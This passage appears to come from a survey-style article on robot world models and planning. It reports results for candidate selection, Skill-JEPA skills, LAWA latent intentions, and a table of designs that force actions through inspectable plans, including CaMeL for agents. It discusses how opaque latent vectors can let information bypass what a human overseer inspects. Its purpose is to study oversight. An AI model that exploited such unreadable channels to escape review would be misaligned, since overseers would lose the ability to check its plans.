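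Researchers saved 48 situations from four RoboCasa tasks and sampled 16 candidate action sequences in each. For every candidate, they restored the situation in simulation, executed the first 16 actions, and let the same policy finish the task. Choosing candidates at random led to success 68.9% of the time. Always choosing a successful candidate when one existed would have raised the rate to 79.2%, so a better selection rule could gain at most about ten percentage points.

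None of the three rules tested for choosing among the candidate pictures improved task success. Choosing by the network's own estimate of future success gave a 66.7% success rate, as did using a vision-language model to judge progress from the pictures. Choosing the picture most similar to the present scene gave 68.8%. But in 42 of the 48 situations, all the candidates succeeded or all failed, so the choice made no difference. The remaining six are too few to show that any rule is worse than chance.

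A second test used 64 new situations and executed all 32 actions of each block. Choosing at random gave 50.2%, choosing by the network's own estimate gave 51.6%, and the best possible choice gave 59.4%. The team also tried 17 rules for choosing among four candidates per decision, in complete runs on 24 tasks. Success ranged from 64.3% to 66.8%, compared with 65.9% when the robot used a single sampled candidate.

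Part of the problem may be that the predictions look so alike. In a separate sample of 194 decisions, the predicted pictures for different candidates differed by an average of only 0.6% in pixel value. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues didn't keep images of what happened after each candidate, so they can't tell whether the pictures failed to show the important differences or the rules overlooked them.

This doesn't contradict the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose network uses features of the prediction to compute an action. Here the actions already exist, and the predicted pictures are supposed to show which one is better. An overseer's task is much more like this one, since a person who reviews plans also has to judge existing actions by their predicted results.

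### Goals that are many steps away

Planning gets harder with distance because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu et al., 2026) identifies another cause. CEM draws its first candidate action sequences from a bell curve, but the world model has learned from recordings of purposeful movement. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot with eight joints has to walk through a maze, a random candidate sends unrelated commands to all eight joints and makes the robot twitch. The recordings contain hardly any twitching, so the model's predictions for such candidates are unreliable.

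Their remedy is to search over learned *skills*, vectors that each stand for four consecutive actions. During training, an encoder turns each recorded group of four actions into a skill, and a decoder turns it back into actions. The world model learns to predict what follows from a skill. The encoder and decoder also receive the robot's current latent state, so the same skill can produce a different leg movement when the robot is standing differently.

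For this to help the planner, the skills in the training data have to be distributed like the candidates it will sample. Let $q$ be the distribution of skills that the recordings contain for a given state, $\pi_0$ the bell curve from which the planner starts, and $e(l)$ the model's prediction error for skill $l$. If no error can exceed $B$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{l\sim\pi_0}[e(l)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{l\sim q}[e(l)] + B\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

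The average error on the planner's first candidates is at most the average error on the training data plus a penalty for the difference between the two distributions. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures this difference and is zero when they are identical. The penalty is $0.1B$ when $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0.02, and $B$ when it is 2, at which point the bound is uninformative. To keep $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ small, training includes a term that pushes the skills towards the bell curve.

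The team compared skills with raw actions in three JEPA world models, using the same recordings, planner and number of steps per decision. The table gives average success on AntMaze.

| Distance to the goal | Raw actions (% success) | Skills (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| One maze cell | 49 | 83 |
| Two cells | 0.4 | 38 |
| Three cells | 0 | 21 |
| Four cells | 0 | 6 |

On four easier tasks, as the goal distance rose from 20 to 80 steps, success fell from 87% to 42% with raw actions and from 92% to 62% with skills. The exception was Reacher, the two-jointed arm, where skills made no difference.

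Without the term that pushes skills towards the bell curve, planning with skills was no better than planning with raw actions on one of the four tasks and clearly worse on the other three. Skills mainly made the model more accurate on the planner's own candidates, which is consistent with the inequality, and didn't make it more accurate on its training data. The inequality covers only the first round of candidates and one prediction step, so it can't explain everything that happens in a longer search.

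More search sometimes lowered task success. In Two-Rooms, with goals 80 steps away, sampling skills once and taking the best succeeded 94% of the time, but repeated refinement with CEM reduced this to 69%. This looks like the problem of adversarial plans again. A planner can therefore sometimes run faster and reach distant goals more often by searching less.

The recordings limit which short movements the planner can use. This restricts the search less than a policy that suggests entire routes does, because the planner can still combine the movements in new orders. But it may be unable to find a movement that nobody has recorded.

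### Learned codes in place of readable plans

Skill-JEPA's planner outputs a list of learned vectors, and a person can't tell from the numbers whether the robot will turn left or step over something. The list alone doesn't determine the action either, because the decoder also uses the latent state. An overseer who inspects only the skills will therefore miss camera information that can affect the motors through the latent state.

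The design can still keep the bottleneck, however, by decoding the complete plan before the robot moves, using the observed state for the first skill and predicted states for the later ones. An overseer can then treat the decoded joint commands as the plan. A program can check them against limits, but for the four-legged robot each skill becomes 32 joint commands, which a person can hardly read either. The overseer still has to rely on the world model to learn where the robot will go.

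Li and colleagues make a similar trade in their system LAWA, which replaces the predicted video with *latent intentions*, short sequences of vectors that represent how the scene should change. A separate network learns these vectors by compressing the difference between successive video frames. This network needs no record of the robot's commands, so it can also learn from videos of people using their hands.

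| Design | RoboCasa, all data (% success) | RoboCasa, a tenth of the data (% success) | Changed surroundings (% success) | Time per block of actions (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No run-time prediction | 76.3 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 196.5 |
| Predicted video | 78.8 | 64.1 | 70.4 | 593.1 |
| Latent intentions (LAWA) | 80.8 | 65.6 | 74.4 | 338.5 |

LAWA is faster than the design that generates video and slightly more successful, but its lead in success depends largely on the extra videos of people. Without them, LAWA scored 76.3% on RoboCasa and the video design 78.3%. LAWA also handled reworded instructions badly, succeeding in 62.8% of those tests compared with 91.8% for the video design.

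The robot uses these intentions. Adding strong random noise to them lowered success from 80.8% to 52.2%, and shuffling their order lowered it to 56.4%. But the action part also receives the current image, so the intentions are not a planning bottleneck, and the image may explain many of the remaining successes.

Nobody has chosen a meaning for any of the vectors, although calling them intentions might suggest that someone can find out what the robot intends. During training, the targets come from a fixed list of codes, which might have served as a small vocabulary. At run time, however, the system uses continuous values without rounding them to the nearest code, so their decimals can carry extra information, as they did in the concept bottleneck models.

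This lack of readable states is common. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 papers that present world models, most of which generate video or other visible scenes. Only six of the models let a user query objects or physical quantities, such as a cup's position or weight, while the model runs.

### Measured losses and gains

The table collects comparisons from the whole range of designs. Differences in success are in percentage points unless noted otherwise. They come from different tasks, so their sizes can't be used to rank the designs.

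| Design | What the design forces through the plan | Compared with | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL for several agents (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | Tool calls, through a program written in advance | Agents without CaMeL | −21.6 on average, −13.4 for the two strongest models |
| CaMeL on a desktop (Foerster and colleagues) | Clicks and typing, through a program written in advance | The same model without the constraint, on tasks it had solved | Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 28% of them at the first attempt |
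| Markovian training (Viteri and colleagues) | Answers, through a short text | The same training with the question visible | −3.6 on average |
| Stated driving commands (Wagner and colleagues) | The car's path, through a few commands | The model's own path | Between −0.39 and +1.34 on a ten-point scale, with eight of ten models better |
| V-JEPA 2-AC (Assran and colleagues) | Arm movements, through a search over predictions | Octo, a direct policy | +37 on average over seven tasks, at 16 seconds per action |
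| Policy with search (Fu and colleagues) | Motor commands, through a search over predictions | The same policy without search | +4.8 on average |
| Skill-JEPA (Couso Coddou and colleagues) | Motor commands, through a search over learned skills | The same search over raw actions | +20 for goals 80 steps away |
| Video first, then actions (Yuan, Dong and colleagues) | Nothing, because the action part also sees the camera image | No run-time prediction | −0.5 on RoboTwin and +0.4 on LIBERO, at 810 instead of 190 milliseconds |
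| Video and actions together (Zhou and colleagues) | Nothing, for the same reason | No run-time prediction | +0.9 on familiar tasks and +14 in changed surroundings, at 286.9 instead of 62.0 milliseconds |
| Latent intentions (Li and colleagues) | Nothing, for the same reason | No run-time prediction | +4.5 with all the data, at 338.5 instead of 196.5 milliseconds |

Agents lose the most when they have to write a plan before seeing what they will work with, as CaMeL's planning model does. The question-answering model loses much less, probably because it reads the question before it writes.

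The constraint helps when the part it replaces is weak, as it was in most of the driving models but not in the two best ones. If direct policies and decoders keep improving, that part may no longer be weak in other systems, and a gain measured on today's models may turn into a loss.

Speed also favors skipping the complete video. Simple-WAM is nearly four times as fast as a robot that completes its predicted video and usually at least as successful, so an engineer who compares only success rates and delays has good reason to prefer it. The engineer could still have the robot occasionally generate the complete video for a person to watch, but that video would be only a displayed plan, because the robot would no longer compute its actions from it.
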